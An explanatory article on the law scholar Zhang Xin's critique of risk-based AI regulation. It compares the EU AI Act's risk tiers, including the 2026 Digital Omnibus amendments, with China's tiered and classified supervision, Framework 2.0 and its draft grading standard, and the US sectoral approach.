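# Zhang Xin on tiered, risk-based AI regulation and the EU AI Act

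## Zhang Xin and the two systems she compares

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) ranks AI systems by the harm they could do and imposes heavier legal duties for the more dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. China has a related principle, tiered and classified regulation (分级分类, in official texts often 分类分级), under which regulators sort AI by type and grade it by level, and the duties differ accordingly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, when most commercial AI was narrow AI, meaning that it did one defined job, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications. A large language model that can both draft contracts and tutor children is harder to place on a scale of risk. The law scholar Zhang Xin argues that none of the existing European, Chinese or American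 approaches fits such a model well.

Zhang works at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing and writes on algorithm governance and generative AI. She was an associate professor of law there in January 2024, when *AI revolution*, a feature by Yang and Liu (2024) in the newspaper China Daily, quoted her at length. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the month before. Zhang said in the interview that generative AI "overturns the regulatory frameworks previously established based on narrow AI", because people can apply it in many settings and its risks therefore keep changing. UIBE's introduction to the interview also highlights her point that governance should fit the AI value chain, the sequence of actors from model developer through adapter and service provider to user. She labels the EU model risk-based, the Chinese one subject-based and the American one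 application-based, and wants to replace all three. Her view of the EU model is of interest partly because she is not defending a Chinese alternative. She also thinks it matters a good deal whose rules prevail, and pointed to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become the standard elsewhere. Her opinions are a poor guide to what Beijing will do, though. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that academic debate in China remains intense but seems to have limited influence on policy.

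### The EU AI Act's four tiers

The European Union (2024) adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, including China. Purely military systems and systems built only for scientific research are exempt. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawyers usually describe the Act as having four risk tiers, which DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

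The unacceptable tier consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU safety legislation for goods such as medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by this legislation, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment before sale. Diagnostic software that reads X-rays would typically qualify. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides whether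 this exemption applies, but must document the decision and register the system. A system that profiles individuals cannot be exempted.

For systems that stay in the tier, the duties are heavy. The Act requires the provider to run a risk management process over the system's whole life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and build the system so that it logs events automatically. A human overseer must be able to override the output or stop the machine. For remote biometric identification the rule is stricter still: in most cases nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. (A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties.)

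The limited-risk tier consists of transparency duties in Article 50. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, so the tiers overlap more than summaries tend to suggest. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the minimal-risk tier, which has no duties of its own. Other laws still apply to them, especially data protection law, and the 2024 text also expected every provider and professional user of AI to train its staff.

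A system's tier normally depends on its intended purpose. Article 3 of the Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same text-analysis program is therefore minimal-risk if it is sold to sort customer emails but high-risk if it is sold to rank job applicants. A business that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. There are exceptions. For example, the ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that distort people's behaviour whether or not they were built to do so, and general-purpose AI models, which have no single purpose to classify, come under separate rules.

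### Sorting by type and grading by level

The Chinese phrase joins two operations. 分类 (*fenlei*) means sorting AI applications into types, such as medical or financial, or by what they do, such as writing text or steering a vehicle. 分级 (*fenji*) means grading them by level, from harmless to very dangerous. Chinese regulators want to know both before they assign duties, because the type helps determine which rules an application needs and which ministry should write them, while the level helps determine how strict the rules should be. Type alone is a poor guide to strictness, since a hospital may use AI both to book appointments and to dose drugs.

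The principle entered the rules on generative AI with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 3 commits the state to "包容审慎和分类分级监管" (tolerant and prudent, tiered and classified supervision) of these services. The Measures do not define any types or levels. Article 16 instead requires the competent national authorities to draw up "相应的分类分级监管规则或者指引" (corresponding tiered and classified regulatory rules or guidelines) suited to the technology and to the sectors that use it. This wording allows the authorities to issue only non-binding guidelines. The closest thing to a working threshold in the Measures is in Article 17, which requires providers to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms if their services can sway public opinion or mobilise people. That test concerns political and social influence, so a medical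 tool could fall outside it no matter how dangerous its mistakes are.

Detailed grading came two years later, as guidance. On September 15, 2025, the standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. The national computer emergency response centre organised the framework's drafting. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, the framework covers nearly thirty risks, from political content to weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and its acknowledgments list companies such as Alibaba and Huawei alongside research laboratories and universities.

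The first version of the framework, from 2024, had sorted risks into types without attaching requirements to levels, a contrast with the EU that DLA Piper drew at the time. Version 2.0 adds a way to grade them. As SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes it, an assessor looks at three things:

- the application scenario, or what the AI is for and where it operates;
- its level of intelligence;
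- the scale on which people use it.

The result is one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and stress that the framework is not binding. Its drafters want sector regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields, which is roughly what Article 16 had provided for.

Ten days after the release, TC260 began seeking organisations to help turn the grading into a formal national standard. A draft followed on July 15, 2026. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the draft's Chinese title, which contains four characters, 分类分级, that also appear in the Interim Measures.

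The draft shows more clearly than the framework how the two operations fit together. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, the developer or operator first identifies the kinds of risk involved by sorting the application by its scenario (finance, healthcare, education and so on), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and how capable and autonomous it is. The grade then depends on how likely each risk is and how severe its impact would be, and the strictest result applies to the whole application. For example, if an AI application that advises hospital nurses on which patients to see first has a "general" risk of a data leak but a "major" risk to patients, it is graded as major. An appendix lists risks in five domains, including cognition, which roughly means AI's influence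 on what people think and believe. Operators are expected to reassess the grade as circumstances change.

On paper, Framework 2.0's way of grading risk is closer to the EU's than the different vocabulary suggests. Both define risk by probability and severity, and both start from an application's purpose. The EU also takes scale and autonomy into account, but it does so when the Commission revises the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Before adding a use under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission must consider how widely the system is used, how independently it acts and whether people can undo the harm. Once a use is listed, the number of customers makes no difference, so a tool for screening job applicants is high-risk whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Under Framework 2.0, scale would count in grading each AI application.

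The larger difference is that an EU tier carries legal duties, while a Chinese level currently carries none of its own. Even when final, the draft standard would most likely be a recommended one. China Briefing, a business advisory service, expects it to matter anyway, because Chinese regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, and because state-owned enterprises may write it into their tenders. It also thinks stricter filing or licensing duties could later attach to the upper levels, which is plausible but still a forecast. Companies may have some time to prepare, because the same article gives September 13, 2027 as the last day for comments on the draft. That date could be a mistake for 2026, which would make the comment period sixty days instead of fourteen months.

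### China's unfinished AI law

A general AI law could give the levels legal force, but China does not have one. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work toward an AI law. Scholars soon circulated their own proposal, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed. According to China Briefing, a comprehensive law then disappeared from the 2025 legislative agenda, and the government turned to pilots, standards and narrower rules.

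A comprehensive AI law returned to the government's plans in 2026. On May 11 the State Council published a work plan that called for faster progress on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature's standing committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in the newspaper Legal Daily, quotes that plan as saying that the bodies concerned should press on with research and drafting, and that the committee would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. This put the law among the projects in preparation, with no date for a vote. By the middle of the year the government had not published an official draft.

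The two scholars in that interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, defend writing rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow, and they do not see the delay as a failure. In the English excerpts, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they argue that industries differ too much in their risks for general provisions to be precise. They would also raise the existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessment to a higher legal rank when the time is right.

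The government has since repeated that it wants to move faster. On July 31, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI Law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a report from the technology news site IT之家. On November 4, a day after another of the agency's press conferences, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), reported that China would accelerate "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation, and that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

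## Zhang Xin's argument for replacing all three regulatory models

Zhang made her main argument well before China's current push for an AI law, in *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑战与治理型监管* (2023), an article on the challenges that generative AI poses for algorithmic governance. The journal Modern Law Science (现代法学) published it in May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Interim Measures took effect three months later. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act seven months after the article appeared, so the EU model she considered was the Commission's 2021 proposal and the amendments then under discussion.

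In the abstract, Zhang argues that four technical features of large models challenge the principles behind existing algorithm rules. She says the three leading regulatory models took shape before such AI existed and do not fully fit it, so regulators should move to a new model, which she calls governance-oriented regulation (治理型监管). The abstract gives no examples or detailed objections, so readers can only infer how she would apply her argument to a particular EU tier.

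### Four features of large models

The four features are enormous scale, a huge number of parameters (the numerical values that a model adjusts during training), extreme scalability and an extremely wide range of uses. The first two overlap, since the number of parameters is one measure of scale, though scale presumably also covers training data and computing power. The Chinese term for scalability, 易扩展性, is ambiguous and could mean that developers can easily make the models bigger or that other companies can easily build on them. The second meaning matters more to a lawyer because it involves more companies.

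Zhang writes that these features challenge algorithmic governance in every respect, and she lists its three core principles as transparency, fairness and accountability. She does not say in general terms which features challenge which principles, but some of the connections are clear.

Transparency, for example, may be harder to provide with a large language model than with a simpler program. A bank that uses a simple scoring program can tell a rejected borrower which facts counted against them, such as a low income or missed payments. If the bank uses a large language model instead, it may have no such list to give. Even if the developer published all of the model's parameters, the borrower would still not know why the bank rejected them.

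Fairness is harder to test when a model has many uses. An auditor can check a hiring tool by comparing how often it rejects equally qualified men and women. But a company may use the same general-purpose model to screen applicants, answer customers and summarise medical notes, and the model may treat people evenly in one task but not in another. The developer also cannot test the model's fairness in uses that nobody has thought of yet.

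As for accountability, the China Daily feature by Yang and Liu describes a New York lawyer who put fictitious legal research in a court filing after asking ChatGPT for help. The lawyer was plainly at fault for not checking the research, but OpenAI's duty to the court is less clear because it had not built ChatGPT specifically for legal research. If another company had adapted the model and sold it to law firms, that company might also have been at fault.

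The four features do not support Zhang's conclusion equally well. Size makes a model hard to explain, but many narrow systems were also hard to explain, including the neural networks that recognise faces. A regulator could still say what a face recognition system was for and who was using it. When a model has a wide range of uses, regulators can no longer start from its purpose and users. Zhang also relied on this feature when she spoke to China Daily half a year later.

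### Three models from the "1.0 era"

Zhang assigns one model to each of the three big jurisdictions and says all three models took shape in the "1.0 era" of traditional AI.

In her paper's abstract, Zhang does not object to any particular tier of the EU's risk-based model. She comes closest to giving a specific reason for replacing the model in the interview, where she says the risks of generative AI are "inherently dynamic". Applied to the AI Act, this would be an objection to using a system's intended purpose to decide its tier. A regulator who classified general-purpose models by their most dangerous possible use would put nearly all of them in the high-risk tier. A regulator who relied on the provider's own description might find only "a general assistant". In either case, the regulator would learn little about the risk to a particular person.

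The American model is application-based, so duties depend on the field in which AI is used. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews medical devices that contain AI, while other agencies deal with lending or employment. This works reasonably well when each product belongs to one field, but a general-purpose model is used in many fields, and an agency that oversees only one has little reason to examine the model as a whole.

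Zhang describes China's model as subject-based (基于主体), where the "subject" is the legal person who bears the duties, such as the company that provides a service. China's rules on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media, took effect in January 2023 and give separate duties to service providers, the companies that supply the technology, and users. The Interim Measures later put most of the responsibility on the service provider. They treat a company that builds a legal advice app on somebody else's model as a provider, even if it has never seen the training data. This example postdates Zhang's article but illustrates the misfit she has in mind.

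Zhang therefore faults her own country's system on the same grounds as the other two, and she does not call it tiered. That was a fair description in 2023, even though Chinese officials often use the phrase 分级分类 ("tiered and classified"). Article 23 of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already provided for tiered and classified management, but under it the authorities were to grade service providers, by criteria such as the number of users and the ability to influence public opinion. Tiering was thus a way of deciding how closely to watch each company, which was consistent with a subject-based model.

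Qin Ruibiao of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics categorizes existing regulation differently from Zhang. Qin's *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (2024) counts risk classification and grading among the core strategies of the Interim Measures, along with platform responsibility and transparency. Much like Zhang, Qin concludes that the strategy is rooted in the era of traditional AI and does not yet fit large models, but Qin counts tiering as part of what is out of date.

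Zhang's three labels are also simplifications. The EU's list of high-risk uses consists of applications, and the AI Act gives different duties to providers and professional users. China wrote its deep synthesis rules for one family of applications. The labels are best read as descriptions of what each jurisdiction looks at first.

In the Chinese abstract, Zhang writes that the three models are "难以充分适配" (hard to adapt fully) to the new generation of AI, and that each has a different kind of limitation. This is milder than saying that they fail. The English abstract omits that sentence and moves directly from the models' origin in the era of narrow AI to the need for a "holistic transformation". That alone would be a weak argument, since a rule can outlive the technology lawmakers wrote it for. Product liability law, for instance, is older than software, but courts can still apply it to a car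 with a computer in it. The argument therefore needs the Chinese sentence about poor fit, and the evidence for poor fit has to come from how the rules work in practice.

### Governance-oriented regulation

Zhang's replacement has three features. The first is open coordination of regulatory authority (监管权的开放协同). In China this would at least mean the CAC shares the work with the ministries responsible for fields such as health and transport. "Open" suggests she might also give a role to bodies outside government, such as companies or research institutes, but this is unclear from the abstract.

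Second, regulators should combine different methods. They could use binding law for some problems and technical standards or audits for others. In the interview, Zhang described a related idea, "smart regulation", or using AI to regulate AI. For example, a regulator might have one model send thousands of test questions to another and flag the dangerous answers. Zhang said global governance was likely to move toward smart regulation, but did not discuss what happens when the supervising model makes mistakes.

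The third feature is that regulatory measures should be compatible and consistent (兼容一致). On this view, a developer that has already given one authority a safety assessment should not have to meet contradictory requirements from another. The same reasoning could apply between countries, for instance to a Chinese company that sells in Europe.

All three features concern how regulators work, whereas each of the models that Zhang wants to replace has a trigger that determines when a duty applies and to whom. The trigger is a level of risk in the EU, a kind of actor in China and a field of use in the United States. Governance-oriented regulation, as she outlines it in her abstract, has no such trigger. Legislators who adopted it would still have to decide whether a hospital's chatbot needs stricter testing than a game's, and they could use risk tiers to do so. Her proposal is therefore easier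 to combine with the EU's approach than her call for a complete overhaul suggests.

Her point about the value chain comes closer to supplying a trigger. If governance should fit the chain, duties could depend on a company's position in it. The original developer might have to test the model for dangerous abilities and tell its customers about known weaknesses. A company that adapts the model for medical use would test it on medical questions, and the hospital would make sure a doctor checks the answers. This would help with the accountability problem, because each company would answer for what it can control. It would also be recognisably subject-based, with the single "provider" split into several actors, so in this respect Zhang may be closer to revising the Chinese model than abandoning it.

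The only evidence for this part of her view, however, is a single sentence in UIBE's introduction to the China Daily feature. In the feature itself, Zhang mentions a value chain only once, in an economic sense, when she warns that people in developing countries may gain nothing from the value chain that AI creates. The division of duties among developer, adapter and hospital illustrates what she might want, but she may have a different division in mind.

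### Changing risks and international influence

The interview describes the risks more fully than the abstract. Zhang distinguished between problems that generative AI makes worse and problems that are new. Traditional AI already posed risks of privacy violations, threats to data security and algorithmic bias, but she thinks generative AI makes these problems more complex and harder to detect and remedy. The new risks include job losses, the spread of false information and "hallucinations", in which a model presents invented material as fact. She said many of these become apparent only when people deploy the technology in new settings.

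If she is right, even a careful assessment before release will miss some of the risk, and regulators will need to reassess the model once people have found new uses for it. But this only partly supports her case against the EU. A law can require providers to monitor their products after sale, and the AI Act requires a risk management process throughout the life of a high-risk system. Her objection is strongest against the initial decision about which systems count as high-risk.

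Yang and Liu note in their feature that the EU's political agreement on the Act covered systems such as ChatGPT, but Zhang does not assess those provisions in the remarks they quote. Her interview is therefore not a judgment of the final AI Act.

Much of what Zhang Xin said was about power. She argued that countries were racing to regulate partly because those that write persuasive rules gain a competitive edge, and that the EU had already earned "regulatory dividends" from regulating social media. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law also quoted in the feature, agreed that the countries that act fastest can gain influence over key standards. But Zhang Linghan added that the lack of a global consensus had led countries to adopt different legislative goals and technical standards, which makes cooperation harder. A race to write the rules could well make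 that problem worse.

Zhang Xin expected global governance to develop in three directions. The first was smart regulation. The second was "legalization", meaning more binding law, because self-regulation by AI companies was not enough. The third was a more inclusive approach that considers developing countries' interests, and she believed China would play a significant role in it.

To support her concern for developing countries, Zhang cited research indicating that advances in AI strengthen developed countries much more than developing ones. The most advanced applications, and the industries best placed to benefit from them, are in rich countries, while workers in poor countries could be among the first to lose their jobs. This concern conflicts slightly with her remarks about competition. A country that wants its rules to give it an advantage has a reason to finish them quickly, before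 others can object, but including poorer countries takes time and means accepting some of their demands. Zhang did not say which aim should take priority.

### Fairness and impact assessment

The following year, Zhang wrote more specifically about China's shortcomings in *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (Zhang, 2024), an article in Peking University's law journal 中外法学 on how Chinese rules deal with algorithmic fairness. She classifies fairness by subject (individuals or groups) and by stage of the technical life cycle (starting point, process or outcome). A lender that treats two people with the same finances alike is fair to individuals in one common sense, but it might still reject one ethnic group far more often than another. Training data that contain few women would be a problem at the starting point, even before anyone used the model to make a decision.

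Judging the Chinese rules by this scheme, she finds them unsystematic, hard to put into practice and unbalanced in coverage. She also finds that they lack governance tools and have blind spots for both general-purpose and specific AI. This last finding complicates the 2023 argument. If the rules also leave gaps for AI built to do one job, the arrival of large models cannot fully explain their faults, because some of the rules did not work well enough even for the technology they were written for.

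Her remedies are more concrete than the three features of governance-oriented regulation. She would make non-discrimination the minimum standard for all algorithms. Lawmakers would keep a list of protected characteristics that can change over time and differ from case to case, and authorities would review suspected discrimination under a consistent and predictable framework. She also proposes algorithmic impact assessments to determine both whether an algorithm is lawful and whether using it is necessary. For example, an employer's software for scoring applicants' facial expressions might be lawful but still fail the assessment because an ordinary interview would do. These proposals are compatible with risk tiers. The EU could require such an assessment only for high-risk systems, and China could reserve it for the upper levels of its own scale.

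### Tiered regulation in Zhang's 2025 commentary

By the spring of 2025, Zhang was describing China's system differently. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary for the state-run newspaper Global Times (环球时报), Zhang (2025) responded to Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo on AI. The byline identifies her as a professor at UIBE's law school and director of its research centre for the digital economy and legal innovation.

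Most of the commentary explains the official goal that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Zhang treats safety as the minimum requirement and defines reliability as a system's ability to keep working as intended, especially in critical fields. She takes control to mean that people must be able to intervene in the development and operation of AI, correct it and if necessary shut it down. She also credits China with using its algorithm filing system to track deep synthesis and generative AI services.

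Zhang discusses 分级分类 (tiering and classification) only in her passage on emergency response. She writes that China combines its tiered and classified framework for AI applications with emergency measures that differ "根据不同场景的风险等级" (according to the risk levels of different scenarios). She thinks this lets the authorities block risks precisely while leaving innovators some room for trial and error. A fault in an AI system that controls a power grid would presumably call for a faster and more drastic response than one in a shopping assistant.

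In this sentence, the scenario helps determine the risk level, and the level determines the response. Zhang does not propose scenario-based regulation (场景化规制), in which each scenario would have its own rules, as an alternative to grading. She does not mention the EU's tiers either, and she confines the point to emergencies, so the sentence does not show how she would allocate ordinary duties such as testing or documentation.

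It is also unclear how much of this system existed. She writes as if China already applied it, but the non-binding risk levels of Framework 2.0 did not appear until September of that year. Zhang was unlikely to criticize Chinese regulation in a commentary on a speech by Xi in a state-run newspaper, so her praise there for China's "institutional toolbox" is weak evidence that she had dropped her earlier criticism. One idea does carry over from 2023. As the next step, she calls for a model in which "soft and hard law" work together, which is close to the mixture of methods she had wanted from governance-oriented regulation.

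## Where Zhang and the EU AI Act disagree, and what the evidence shows

Zhang's 2023 article criticised a draft of the Act. Some of what she objected to has since changed, because EU negotiators later agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Her main doubt still applies to the final text, because regulators have to grade an AI system's risk before they know everything people will do with it. How serious this is depends on how well the Act handles new uses and how much protection people would lose under a looser system.

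### Grading risk before the use is known

The same language model can fall under three tiers of the EU AI Act at once. Suppose a software company uses one model to build three products for shops, an ad writer, a chatbot that answers customers' questions and a tool that ranks job applicants. The ad writer is minimal-risk for the shops that use it, although Article 50 requires its provider to mark the generated text in a way that machines can detect. The chatbot is limited-risk. The ranking tool is high-risk, and it cannot be exempted because it profiles people.

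This is less of a problem for the Act than it seems, because the tiers apply to products, and each of these products has a purpose that its seller knows and advertises. An applicant who is turned down for a job has more at stake than a shopper who reads a dull slogan, and a law that treated the three alike would be worse. The seller also cannot easily avoid the high-risk tier by redesigning the ranking tool. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a human reviewer does not in itself take a product out of Annex III. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that splitting a system into several cooperating AI agents does not help either, except for separable parts that do strictly procedural or preparatory work.

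The Act is difficult to apply when nobody sells a hiring tool, as when the manager of a small shop pastes forty CVs into a general-purpose assistant and asks for the best five. If this changes the assistant's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the shop its provider, and the shop owes the high-risk duties for software that it cannot inspect. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to release it from this duty. It is also debatable whether pasting in CVs changes the assistant's intended purpose. If it is only a use that the provider did not intend, perhaps nobody owes the provider's duties.

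Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, anticipated much of this three months before Zhang's article appeared. They pointed out that the user, not the provider, determines whether a general-purpose system is put to a risky use. The draft Act at the time let providers avoid the high-risk duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, which left them almost no incentive to make the model itself safe. Duties that began only with a high-risk use would come too late, because biases in the training data would already have spread to every product built on the model. But putting all such models in the high-risk tier could lead to serious over-regulation.

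Their diagnosis is close to Zhang's, but they wanted to extend the Act, while she wanted to replace the approach behind it. They proposed a "general-risk" category with its own duties, and regular monitoring for systemic risks, modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They also wanted regulators to check whether the terms providers impose on users are fair.

The final Act includes much of the first two proposals. Chapter V regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever people use them for. Providers must generally document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

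Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), single calculations such as an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

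In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see these rules as a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. The rules weaken Zhang's objection, since a regulator can require tests for dangerous abilities without knowing who will use the model or why. The threshold relies on scale, one of the four features she listed. But EU lawmakers also partly conceded her point in Chapter V, because they stopped relying on purpose for these models. The chapter also does little for the shop's applicants. Systemic risk means large-scale effects on the EU market or on society, and a model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still rank women's CVs lower than men's.

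Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, criticises the same rules from the other side. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach but that the Act does not follow it consistently. He thinks a risk-based law should regulate applications rather than technology, since a general-purpose model has no particular application and nobody can say how likely or severe a given harm is. He adds that the compute threshold ignores the model's design, training quality and context of use, and that smaller models can be just as risky. He also says France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold.

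CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the paper, so Ebers's arguments for lighter duties should be read with some caution. His point about general-purpose models is stronger, and it supports Zhang's case. If probability and severity mean little for a model without a particular use, then AI regulation cannot consist only of risk tiers, and the EU needed a different kind of rule for the models themselves.

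### How rigid the tiers are

Ebers also thinks the high-risk tier is too crude. Annex III is a closed list of typical uses, so a product's tier depends on its category rather than the danger it poses. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under the list just because of the sector that uses it, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. But a health program that does not legally count as a medical device may endanger patients without being classified as high-risk.

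Ebers finds little evidence behind the choice of categories. The European Commission relied heavily on public consultations while admitting that robust evidence of harm was scarce, and negotiators then added uses with little or no justification. He concludes that the resulting categories are largely arbitrary. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), however, maintain that only systems with significant risks are classed as high-risk.

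The Act can correct at least some of these mistakes, most quickly through the exemption in Article 6(3), which providers apply themselves. It covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the Commission can add or modify grounds for exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that listed systems are harmless, and it must delete a ground if people would otherwise lose protection.

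Article 7 of the Act also lets the Commission add, modify or remove high-risk uses in Annex III by delegated act, without new legislation. The benefits of a use are among the factors the Commission must consider before adding it, though Ebers complains that the Act ignores the benefits of AI. Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether Annex III and the list of prohibited practices need changing. Helberger and Diakopoulos's phrase "difficult-to-change Annex III" described a draft and is too strong for the final text. Ebers thinks the Commission has the tools to fix most of what he criticises.

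These powers are limited. The Commission can add a use only in an area that Annex III already covers, such as employment or education, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It cannot add prohibitions. The Commission can also be slow to use its powers. Its guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, were due by February 2, 2026, and were still in draft in May.

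The AI Act's 2024 list of prohibited practices did not mention "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake sexual images. A yearly review could point out the gap, but only the European Parliament and the Council could add a ban. They did so in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on July 27, 2026. That was fast for the EU, but a long wait for people whose fake images were already circulating. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since December 2, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

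The ban prohibits selling systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems with an innocent purpose if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of them and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. The provider of an ordinary image generator could therefore break the law because of what users do with it. The ban comes close to meeting Zhang's concern about general-purpose systems, but only in this narrow field.

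Lawmakers relied less on intended purpose for one danger in the Omnibus, but more on it for AI built into regulated products. For these products, the Omnibus ties "safety function" closely to what the provider intends and leaves out AI meant solely for convenience or better performance.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, six days before most of them were due to apply. Companies now have until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. This is a real failure but weak evidence for Zhang's position. A law without risk tiers could have been delayed for the same reason if it depended on technical standards, and lawmakers kept the tiers. AKOS's *Digital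 Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, stresses that the risk-based approach remains.

A grace period increases the effect of the delay. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same design after it without meeting the new requirements. A company could release its applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so it helps companies less if they keep rebuilding their products around newer language models.

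Some of the other amendments resemble the cooperation between regulators that Zhang wanted. The Commission can now limit particular duties under the AI Act where product legislation already protects people equally well. Machinery moves to its own sectoral rules, which must offer a consistent level of protection. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, becomes the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model developed within the same corporate group. EU lawmakers made these changes in response to complaints about compliance costs and overlapping rules, without abandoning risk tiers.

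### What flexibility costs

Some Chinese scholars would go further and drop the general scale of risk. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University who translated the Act into Chinese, calls the EU's grading "不科学与僵化" (unscientific and rigid) in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), an article on the legal regulation of AI risk. According to its abstract, he traces the Act's problems to the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly, and he wants China to adopt scenario-based regulation instead. The law would focus on those who apply AI and on the products that contain it. Developers would mostly regulate themselves, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. When private companies cause harm, the courts would deal with it afterwards under tort law.

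For the three products in the example, this might mean leaving the ad writer to advertising law, the chatbot to consumer law and the ranking tool to employment law. This has considerable advantages, because labour inspectors know more about hiring than an AI regulator does, and nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot is riskier than an advertisement.

Relying on tort law is the weak point. An applicant whom the tool ranks 41st out of 200 may never learn that software made the ranking, let alone prove that it was biased. Compensation after the event works better when the damage is obvious, as when a delivery robot runs over someone's foot. The EU's high-risk duties are designed for the applicant's situation, because they require the provider to look for bias before selling the tool. Zhang Xin trusts developers less than Ding does, since she thinks self-regulation is not enough.

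Zhang Linghan, whom China Daily interviewed alongside Zhang Xin, defends flexibility differently. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), she praises China's "small, fast and targeted" rules. Regulators wait until a technology causes concrete problems, write a rule for that application and build on it when the next problem appears. After regulating recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, they turned in 2025 to labelling AI-generated content. Zhang Linghan describes this method as application-oriented, while Zhang Xin calls the Chinese model subject-based. But Zhang Linghan also says the deepfake rules centre on the service provider, so the two descriptions are compatible.

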